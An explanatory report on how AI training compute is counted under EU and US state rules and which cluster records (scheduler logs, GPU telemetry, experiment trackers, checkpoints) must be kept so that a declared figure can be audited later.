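# Keeping Records So That AI Training Compute Can Be Audited Later

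## Training runs, compute figures and why they are checked afterwards

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models the figure has 26 digits or more, and legal duties in the European Union and several US states depend on it. The developer normally calculates the figure itself and reports it in a research paper or in documents that a regulator may ask to see. Keeping records for a compute audit means preserving enough material from the training for somebody else to recalculate the figure months or years later.

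A compute declaration is the summary figure that a developer reports. Source records are the data that machines and software produce during training, such as power readings and logs of which chips ran which job. If a developer keeps the declaration but deletes the source records, nobody can check the figure, including the developer.

### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. Training is the search for weights that make the predictions good, and it consists mostly of multiplication and addition.

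That arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. They are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and a developer links thousands of them into a cluster. *MoFa* (2025), which presents a method for predicting the performance of large training runs, reports that these runs usually take weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one training run in unusual detail, and the run remains a good example although newer models have overtaken Llama 3. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, eight to a server. It ran the work through its own scheduler, MAST, which assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster and records when each job started and ended.

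The run began with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, here 15.6 trillion tokens. At each step, the GPUs divide up one batch of tokens and make their predictions, and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. It then works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and a component called the optimizer moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens and ended with 16 million, so pre-training took somewhat more than a million steps.

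Hardware fails often at this size. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Because all the GPUs work in step, a single fault can force the whole job to restart. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume. *MoFa* lists the contents of a checkpoint as the parameters, the optimizer's state and the seeds of the random number generators. After a failure, the run returns to the latest checkpoint and repeats any steps that came after it, so the chips do more arithmetic than the finished model needed.

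Engineers monitor training runs through telemetry, which is regular readings from the hardware, such as utilisation, power and temperature. Meta's measurements were detailed enough to show throughput varying by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, as midday heat slowed the chips. Engineers commonly record the loss and the run's settings in an experiment tracker, a program that stores them over time.

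The run also changed as it went on. Meta raised the share of mathematics and non-English text in the data. It then increased the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages, which alone took about 800 billion tokens. Six rounds of fine-tuning followed, which is further training on much smaller and more selective data. Meta used examples of good answers first, then pairs of answers that people had ranked. It chose this over reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

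Other developers do use reinforcement learning, and the later stages of training can take a good part of the total compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage, which add up to about 53,000. Fine-tuning accounts for about a third of these and reinforcement learning for less than 2 percent.

### FLOP, and how much is a lot

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which is a rate and relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, incorrectly defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations per second, although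 a cumulative total is an amount rather than a rate.

Meta declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training its largest Llama 3 model. For the main phase, it reported using 16,384 GPUs, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 41 percent of the chip's peak. Together that is roughly 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The times below are compute divided by this speed and leave out interruptions.

| Training compute | Time on Meta's 16,384 GPUs | What the figure marks |
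|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 4 hours | EU: sign of a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 18 days | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | about 67 days | Meta's declaration for Llama 3 405B |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 177 days | California, New York, Illinois: "frontier model" |

### The thresholds and what crossing them triggers

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider, the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The lower EU threshold comes from guidelines, which the European Commission explains in its questions and answers. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, inform companies that build on the model and publish a summary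 of the training content. The Commission treats the threshold as indicative, so a model above it may not qualify and a model below it may. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider may argue in the notification that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as under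 review.

Companies that modify another developer's model also need that developer's training compute figure. Under the guidelines, a company becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it.

Three US states regulate AI models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition is practically the same in the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model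 weights that leads to injury, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If its revenue for the previous year also exceeded $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same effective date for the Illinois law.

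According to WilmerHale, the maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher. In New York, a large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Why the developer supplies the figure

The laws leave developers to estimate their own training compute. An EU provider decides whether it has crossed 10^25 and, if so, notifies the Commission. It sends its technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, only on request. According to WilmerHale, the guidelines accept estimates within a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider whose true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 could acceptably report 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

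In the US states, there may be no compute figure to check. The three statutes list what a transparency report must contain, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but the list does not include training compute. Each developer decides for itself whether it is over the 10^26 threshold. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

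Without the developer's records, outsiders have little to go on. Someone who downloads a model's weights can count the parameters, but can't tell from the file how many tokens the model was trained on or how much fine-tuning came later. Published commentary can be badly wrong. The Brookings article *What is California's AI safety law* puts the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models, but Meta's declared figure for a 2024 model is only 2.6 times lower than the threshold.

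A cloud company that rents out the chips could be a second source of compute figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers total up each customer's compute from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. This would help with developers who rent chips, but not with a run like Llama 3, which Meta trained on its own production clusters. A customer total would also mix training with the customer's other uses of the chips.

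Careful, honest compute figures can still disagree, so a mismatch does not prove that someone lied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* discloses that its GPU-hour table leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The table's line for long-context training, however, counts all the cluster time set aside for that stage, including startup and recovery.

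### Why doubts come late

During training, hardly anyone outside the company is in a position to question its compute figure. Doubts arise after release, when a competitor complains, a former employee leaks a figure that does not match, or an incident leads an authority to ask whether the developer should have been under stricter duties all along. The laws provide channels for some of these concerns. The EU's scientific panel can send the Commission a qualified alert about a model. California and Illinois take incident reports from the public and have separate channels for employees.

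The EU's timetable adds further delay. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a model that reached the EU market in July 2024, when Meta published its Llama 3 paper, the 2027 deadline falls three years after release and even longer after training.

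By the time a compute figure is checked, much of the evidence may be gone, even if everyone acted in good faith. The cluster is running other jobs within days, and engineers who knew why a run restarted in its third week may have left. Much of what a run records is meant to keep it going, and developers have no reason to store it afterwards. Meta logged the communication between its GPUs to diagnose hangs, and used a ring buffer, a fixed-size store in which new entries overwrite the oldest. Checkpoints are an obvious thing to delete because they are so large. At Meta's reported maximum of 4 gigabytes per GPU, one checkpoint from 16,384 GPUs would fill about 65 terabytes.

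An investigator who arrives at that point has five questions to settle.

1. What is being counted? Meta attached its 3.8 × 10^25 to pre-training. Someone has to decide whether the steps repeated after interruptions belong in the total, and the small trial models Meta trained beforehand, and the six rounds of fine-tuning.
2. Which records show it? A scheduler log gives chips and hours, and the run's settings give batches and steps. Neither yields the number of operations without further information.
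3. Who must keep those records, and for how long? A duty to write a figure down differs from a duty to keep the logs behind it.
4. Are the records genuine, and are they complete? The cluster that trained Llama 3 had 24,000 GPUs, of which the pre-training used at most 16,000. A perfectly authentic log of those 16,000 would leave open what the other 8,000 were doing.
5. What does keeping them cost? Storage is part of the price. Checkpoints also contain the model's weights, so every copy kept for an auditor is one more copy that a thief could take.

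## What counts as training compute

The records a developer needs to keep depend on which operations count toward the total. The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Two totals for two thresholds

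The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, and a provider compares this total with the 10^23 threshold. The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which also includes work that improved the model without updating its parameters, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model).

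The wider definition follows recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. It covers activities meant to "enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Suppose a provider spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and fine-tuning, and another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on generating training text for the model. Its direct compute is below 10^25 FLOP, but its cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it has to notify the Commission. It can work this out only if it kept records of the text generation, which may have finished before pre-training began.

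The count also continues after release. The European Commission treats any later development by the same provider as work on the same model, and tells providers below the 10^25 FLOP threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold through updates, so the provider needs logs of each update.

### Counting from the chips

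The annex describes two ways to estimate the total. The hardware-based approach uses this formula:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of accelerators.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak rate of one accelerator in FLOP/s, meaning its theoretical maximum.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved.

If the number of accelerators changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster has more than one type of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

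One of the annex's examples is an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters. Its model card, a public fact sheet, lists 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, so N · L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 GPU-seconds. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 percent. This gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

The developer supplied only the GPU-hours and the chip type. The utilisation is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At the 41 percent utilisation that Meta reported for Llama 3, the same GPU-hours would give 8.9 × 10^22, which is below the threshold.

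Scheduler entries supply N and L. An investigator needs the chip model and the number format to work out H, because an Nvidia H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

U, the utilisation term in the formula, is easy to get wrong. Monitoring tools often report utilisation as the share of time the chip was doing anything. A chip can be busy 100 percent of the time and still achieve only 41 percent of its peak performance, so a provider that puts the busy time into the formula reports about 2.4 times its actual compute. The annex defines U only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, which does not rule out this mistake. Telemetry kept for an audit should therefore come with a note of what the utilisation readings measure.

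### Counting from the model

The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each one. A full pass consists of a forward pass, which makes the predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. For some large language models, the annex simplifies this to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for the approximation.

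The 6 comes from the matrix multiplications in a neural network. In the forward pass, the program multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight per token. The backward pass needs two calculations of the same size, one to find how the loss changes with each weight and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. These add four operations, for a total of six.

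The formula reasonably leaves out the optimizer, which typically does about a dozen operations per weight at each step. Even with Meta's smallest batch, 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes do 24 million operations per weight at each step.

Another example from the annex is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens. Training went through the dataset 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The formula gives 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 10^13, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the annex has 1.5 × 10^23). Using the dataset size of 61 billion as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 164 times too low. The record to keep is the total number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, because it can't be calculated from the dataset size alone.

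The formula doesn't work for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model uses 49 billion per token, so entering the full parameter count would give a compute figure about 33 times too high. The Commission limits the formula to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

It also fails when the model reads very long text. Language models use attention to compare each token with the ones before it, which takes operations but adds no parameters. According to a footnote in the annex, providers can ignore these operations if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. This test is too easy to pass to be useful, since a model with a billion parameters would pass it even with a billion tokens of input.

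The Commission probably meant the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A standard model with k layers and width d has about 12kd² parameters. With T tokens of input, attention adds roughly kdT multiplications and as many additions for each token. This is about T/(12d) of the work the formula counts, so it is small only if the width is much larger than T/12. For a model of width 4,000, attention adds about a sixth of the formula's figure at 8,000 tokens and about 2.7 times the formula's figure at 128,000 tokens.

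To use this approach, an investigator needs the input length at each stage of training and the configuration file, which gives the number of layers, the width and the number of parameters active per token.

### How the two approaches compare

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss the same two approaches in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They find strengths and limitations in both, cite complex architectures as a difficulty, and call for standardised methods. They also suggest using one approach to check the other, and list agreement between the two as one way to verify a declared figure.

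The study gives the opinions of outside experts, which the Commission has not adopted. The experts say that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because few developers publish how they divide up their compute.

Agreement between the two figures is good evidence when they come from different records, because a developer who wanted to hide part of a run would have to alter the scheduler logs and the token counts consistently. Erben and colleagues also note that third parties such as compute providers might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information. A cloud company could check only the hardware-based figure, because it knows the chips and hours but usually not the parameter count or the number of training tokens.

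The check is weaker if the developer calculated U from the model's architecture. Engineers do this by working out how many operations the training needed and dividing by the number the chips could have done at their peak, so putting this U into the hardware formula returns the architecture-based figure. Meta's 41 percent is a U of this kind. For Llama 3 405B, 6 · P · D gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Meta's declaration, but a hardware estimate made with Meta's U would not independently confirm that figure.

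If U comes from measurements on the chips, the hardware figure should usually be somewhat higher than the architecture-based one, because the chips also do work that the finished model did not strictly need. A much lower hardware figure would be harder to explain.

### What goes into the cumulative total

All computation that directly updates the model's weights counts as training compute. For Llama 3, this would include the long-context stage and all six rounds of fine-tuning, which Meta's pre-training figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP leaves out. An auditor would need scheduler entries and token counts for each stage.

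The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples that the developer discards. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The training dataset contains only the 10, so the provider also has to keep the logs of the inference servers, the machines that run a finished model to produce output. These logs need to show which requests were for training data, since the same servers may also answer customers. Generating text takes only forward passes, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, rather than about 6 for training.

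The annex does not mention the answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning. These answers are also generated data that the model learns from, so the general rule seems to cover them.

A provider that merges the weights of several models, or starts from an existing model's weights, must count the compute that went into those weights. If a provider starts from a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 of its own, its total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It needs a record of exactly which weights it started from and a compute figure for the earlier model. If another company trained that model, that company holds the source records behind the figure.

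### What a provider may leave out

The annex also lists compute that providers need not count. Providers need records of this compute too, because an evaluation job and a training job can look alike in a scheduler log.

| What a provider may leave out | Record that supports leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Job labels and evaluation logs |
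| Exploratory research and failed experiments that helped only through what staff learned | Experiment tracker entries, plus evidence that no weights or data went into the model |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the parent's outputs | The new model's starting weights, to show that it did not inherit the parent's |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | Separate scheduler entries for each auxiliary model |
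| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | The run's settings, which show what the chips recomputed |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | A dated copy of the public dataset and a note of where it was published |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute used to generate the discarded 90 counts, but if it discards all the results of a failed data-generation experiment, none of that compute counts. The server logs could look identical in both cases, so an investigator would need a record of which dataset, if any, each batch of generated text ended up in.

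A developer that copies a parent model's weights adds the parent's entire training compute to its own total, while one that trains a new model on the parent's outputs (distillation) does not, although the passes that produced those outputs still seem to count as synthetic data generation. As worded, the annex excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible data regardless of who generated it, so a developer could generate a dataset, publish it and leave out that compute.

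Recomputation explains the mismatch described earlier between 10^25 declared and 1.5 × 10^25 performed. Under the EU rules, the lower figure is the correct one to declare.

The annex does not settle whether to count steps that the chips repeat after a crash. One reason to exclude the repetition is that the updates from the lost steps never reached the finished model. But the hardware formula uses the total time the chips ran, so it includes the repeated steps unless the provider subtracts them. An auditor could work out how many steps were repeated from the restart log and the step number of each checkpoint from which the run resumed.

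Providers "need not" count the listed items but may choose to, so two careful providers could report different totals for the same work. The Commission also notes that the list may change. A provider can recalculate its total under new rules only if it has kept a subtotal for each activity.

### The 30 percent margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training ends. It expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts, when utilisation and the final number of tokens are still forecasts.

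The 30 percent margin applies to the reported figure, which matters near a threshold. A report of 9 × 10^24 covers true totals from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 would fall just outside the margin. A report of 10^25 or less can cover a true total of at most 1.3 × 10^25.

The 30 percent margin covers all errors combined. If a provider assumes 50 percent utilisation and makes no other errors, its estimate is within the margin only if true utilisation was between 35 and 65 percent. After the run, the provider has logs, so a 30 percent margin is generous.

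The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A notification for the 10^25 threshold should state the training compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. These records let an investigator correct a bad assumption and recalculate. They also help the investigator tell whether a 25 percent gap between the declaration and the logs comes from a poor estimate of utilisation, a different reading of the exclusions or a deliberate understatement.

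### Whether the rules have changed since 2025

There is no clear sign that the European Commission has revised its guidelines. The download page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but describes the same 10^23 criterion. The second date differs from the 2025 publication date only in the year, which suggests a dating error rather than a new version.

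The European Commission raised the figure from 10^22 in the consultation draft to 10^23 in the published version, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that its earlier examples included models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, which it decided were not representative.

The 10^25 threshold remains in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold would not by itself change what providers have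 to count.

### California's shorter definition

California's SB 53 defines training compute in two sentences. Its 10^26-operation threshold covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modifications. The definition has no formula, error margin or list of exclusions.

California's law leaves open some cases that the EU annex settles. Suppose a training run needs 8 × 10^25 operations in theory, but the chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 because they recompute intermediate results. An EU provider may report 8 × 10^25. California's law refers to the computing power used to train the model, so on a literal reading this developer is over the threshold and must publish a transparency report.

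Synthetic data could make the California count lower than the EU count. The California definition does not mention it, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data could argue that it was still below 10^26. Under the EU rules, the same model would count as 1.1 × 10^26.

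## The records a large training run leaves behind

The numbers in both compute formulas come from records that a cluster produces for other reasons, such as finding faults and dividing costs between teams. How long these records are kept depends largely on software settings, and some default retention periods are shorter than a training run.

### Scheduler accounting

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that many large clusters use. For each job, its database stores the account that ran it, the machines and accelerators assigned to it, and the start and end times. The number of accelerators multiplied by the running time gives N · L in the hardware-based formula. For example, a job that held 16,384 GPUs for 54 days comes to 21 million GPU-hours. Slurm also counts time when the chips were idle, so these entries give only an upper limit on a job's compute.

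The *slurmdbd.conf* settings manual from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists several other kinds of record. Step records cover the separate programs within a job, suspend records show pauses, and event records show when machines were down. Usage records hold running totals for each cluster and account.

Slurm keeps all of these records forever by default. An administrator can set a time limit for each kind, and Slurm then deletes older entries without saving copies unless the administrator has turned on archiving. By default, it saves those copies in /tmp, a folder for temporary files that many systems empty when they restart.

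If the job records are gone but the usage totals remain, an investigator can see how many GPU-hours an account used, but not which jobs used them. The account's total may be enough to check N · L if the developer gave the training run its own account.

Administrators have a reason to limit how long Slurm keeps job records, as the SchedMD support ticket *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (2025) shows. Slurm can store each job's script, the file of commands that starts it, and these scripts take up a lot of space. SchedMD suggested deleting them sooner to keep the database manageable. But one setting controls the deletion of both scripts and job records, so a site that deletes old scripts also loses the jobs' start and end times. The customer, at the Technical University of Denmark, never deletes job information and wanted a different way to remove the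 scripts.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs Slurm for customers. According to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*, it also sets no time limit on job records, but they last only as long as the cluster exists. A developer who rents a cluster for one run and then shuts it down also deletes the job history, unless someone has copied it.

Other developers train on Kubernetes, which starts and supervises programs packaged in containers. Kubernetes reports changes in the cluster, such as a machine failing, as events. Version 1.33 keeps events for one hour by default, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*. Kubernetes' *Events*, which documents a later version, describes them as "informative, best-effort, supplemental data". The job's own entry, which includes its start and finish times, normally lasts until somebody deletes it. Kubernetes can also log every request it receives, including requests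 to start and stop jobs, but only if an administrator specifies a log file.

### Telemetry from the accelerators

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads the sensors and counters on each GPU. A companion program, DCGM Exporter, makes the readings available to monitoring software. The exporter collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. The 26 default fields in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* include clock speeds, temperatures, memory use, power draw, error codes and several measures of activity.

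The activity fields help an investigator estimate utilisation, the U in the formula. In NVIDIA's sample output, a GPU's main engine was active 99.6 percent of the time and its tensor cores 92.9 percent. Tensor cores do matrix multiplication, so their activity is the better guide to U. The peak rate H depends on which number format the chips were using, which the default fields don't show. The operator has to turn on the counters that separate the work by format.

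If a developer leaves repeated steps out of its total and claims that GPU failures forced it to redo them, the error codes should show faults at the corresponding times.

Each GPU also reports its total energy use since it last booted, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. Subtracting an earlier reading from a later one gives the energy used in between, so an investigator can work out a chip's average power over a day from two readings, provided the chip didn't reboot between them.

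Telemetry doesn't normally show which job a chip was running. NVIDIA describes it as "unaware of the resource manager or job boundaries". DCGM Exporter can label each reading with a job or container, but only if the operator sets this up. Without labels, an investigator needs the scheduler's entries to match each GPU's readings to a job by machine and time. DCGM can also collect statistics for a single job, but the operator chooses how many seconds to keep the data, according to NVIDIA's *Job Statistics*.

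Many clusters store these readings in Prometheus, an open-source monitoring database that keeps data for 15 days by default, according to its *Storage* documentation. With this setting, Prometheus will have deleted the readings from nearly the first three quarters of a 54-day run by the time the run ends. It also keeps its data on a single machine with no second copy, so a disk failure could destroy the rest.

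Keeping all the readings would cost very little. Suppose that each of 16,384 GPUs reports 20 values every 10 seconds and that each value takes up 8 bytes. Every 10 seconds, the cluster produces:

16,384 × 20 × 8 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB

A 54-day run has 466,560 of these intervals, so the total is about 1.2 TB, which fits on one hard disk. Prometheus compresses readings to an average of 1 to 2 bytes each, which would reduce the total to between 0.15 and 0.3 TB. A single 65 TB checkpoint is more than 50 times the size of the uncompressed telemetry.

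A developer can keep the telemetry by changing one Prometheus setting or copying the readings to another database. It has to do this within the first 15 days of the run, before Prometheus starts deleting readings.

### The experiment tracker

The settings and measurements in the experiment tracker help an investigator calculate D, the number of training tokens, which depends on the number of steps, the number of examples in each batch and the length of each example. If any of these changed during the run, as the batch size did for Llama 3, the investigator needs the values for each stage.

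Some trackers also collect telemetry. According to Weights & Biases' *System metrics*, the company's tracker automatically logs GPU utilisation and memory every 15 seconds. An older version of the page, *System Metrics*, also lists each GPU's power draw. These logs could replace readings that Prometheus has deleted, but engineers often start the tracker on only one server. On a cluster of 2,048 servers, the logs would then cover only 8 of the 16,384 GPUs.

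Records in a hosted tracker last only as long as the service. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, the maker of an experiment tracker, which it had worked with on tools for comparing thousands of training runs. Neptune gave customers of its hosted service three months to export their data (Neptune, 2025). According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, it closed the service on 6 March 2026 and permanently deleted all remaining runs, settings, measurements, logs and uploaded files.

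A developer that trained a model in 2025 and missed Neptune's deadline may have no loss curve left, and an investigator can't get one from Neptune. This could matter when the AI Act's 2027 deadline for older models arrives.

### Settings, code and container images

A configuration file records the model's dimensions, the batch size, the input length, the number format and whether the chips recomputed intermediate results. An investigator can use it to calculate how many operations each training step should have taken.

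The settings file may not match what ran. Engineers often override settings when they launch a job, or change them when they restart it after a failure. An investigator needs the settings in force after each restart. Many training programs print these at the top of their logs.

Most developers keep their code in Git, a system that stores every saved version and gives each one an identifying hash. If the training program logs this hash when it starts, an investigator can find the exact code that ran, unless the engineers had made changes they hadn't saved to Git. Git keeps versions indefinitely as long as they are still part of a project's history.

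A container image is a packaged copy of a program and the libraries it needs. Library versions can affect compute because default settings change between versions. Developers often download images from another company's online registry, which may later delete them. Neptune, for example, planned to delete the images for the self-hosted version of its tracker on 8 March 2026 and told customers to download them before then.

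In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that information about how a model was built and deployed is often scattered across experiment trackers, software build logs, configuration files and email threads. They illustrate this with hypothetical cases, such as a bank's chatbot, so it isn't clear how common the problem is among developers of the largest models.

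They also propose a minimum record for pre-training that includes the dataset versions, the model version and enough of the configuration to reproduce the run, and they want developers to log who approved large runs. Their list omits chip-hours and utilisation, so a developer could follow it and still be unable to check its compute against hardware use.

### Data-loader state and checkpoints

The data loader, the part of the training program that feeds text to the model, tracks how far the run has got through each dataset so that the run can resume after a failure without skipping or repeating text. An investigator can use this position to work out D, including repeated passes through the same data.

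Token counts need a note of which tokens they include. In fine-tuning, the program often adds blank tokens to short examples to make them all the same length, and calculates the loss only on the answers. If an example has 1,000 question tokens, 500 answer tokens and 500 blank tokens, a counter that includes only the answer would show 500, although the chips typically do the arithmetic for all 2,000.

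Many programs save the data loader's position in the checkpoint, so deleting a checkpoint deletes the position too. Checkpoints also show the number of parameters and usually the step number. The step numbers and save times of two checkpoints show how fast the run was going between them. For Llama 3 405B with batches of 16 million tokens, 6 · P · D gives 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step. At the speed Meta reported, a step takes about six seconds, so checkpoints saved an hour apart should be about 600 steps apart. A gap of 300 steps would mean the run lost half the hour, perhaps to a restart. A gap of 1,200 steps would suggest the developer used more or faster chips than it declared.

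Engineers commonly keep the latest few checkpoints and some from earlier in the run, and delete the rest to free up space. A list of every checkpoint's step number, time and size would take up very little space and would still show the speed of the run after the files were deleted.

### What disappears first

The table assumes that nobody has changed the settings or made copies.

| Record | Default lifetime | What an investigator loses |
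|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes events | 1 hour | Reports of failures and changes in the cluster |
| GPU readings in Prometheus | 15 days | Measured utilisation, power and faults |
| Checkpoints and data-loader state | Until engineers need the space | Token count and speed of the run |
| Job records in AWS's version of Slurm | Until the customer deletes the cluster | Number of chips and hours |
| Runs in a hosted experiment tracker | Until the customer deletes them or the service closes | Steps, batch sizes and loss |
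| Job records in a developer's own Slurm database | No limit | Number of chips and hours |
| Code and settings in Git | No limit | Model size and operations per step |

A Slurm cluster with default settings loses its utilisation measurements long before its records of chip count and hours. An investigator who arrives a year later could therefore have good figures for chip count and hours but have to rely on the developer's own estimate of utilisation.

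### What published logs show

Few developers publish logs of their training runs. Meta released a logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 language model with 175 billion parameters. The engineers on duty recorded crashes, hardware problems and changes to the settings during about two months of training on 992 GPUs. The paper on the model, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines. It estimates more than 70 automatic restarts from the difference between those two figures.

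A handwritten logbook can record the reasons for decisions, which automatic logs leave out. When the loss shot up, for example, the OPT engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A scheduler entry would show only that one job ended and another began. But people don't write down everything the software does, which is why the number of automatic restarts is only an estimate. An auditor who has to subtract repeated steps needs to know about every restart.

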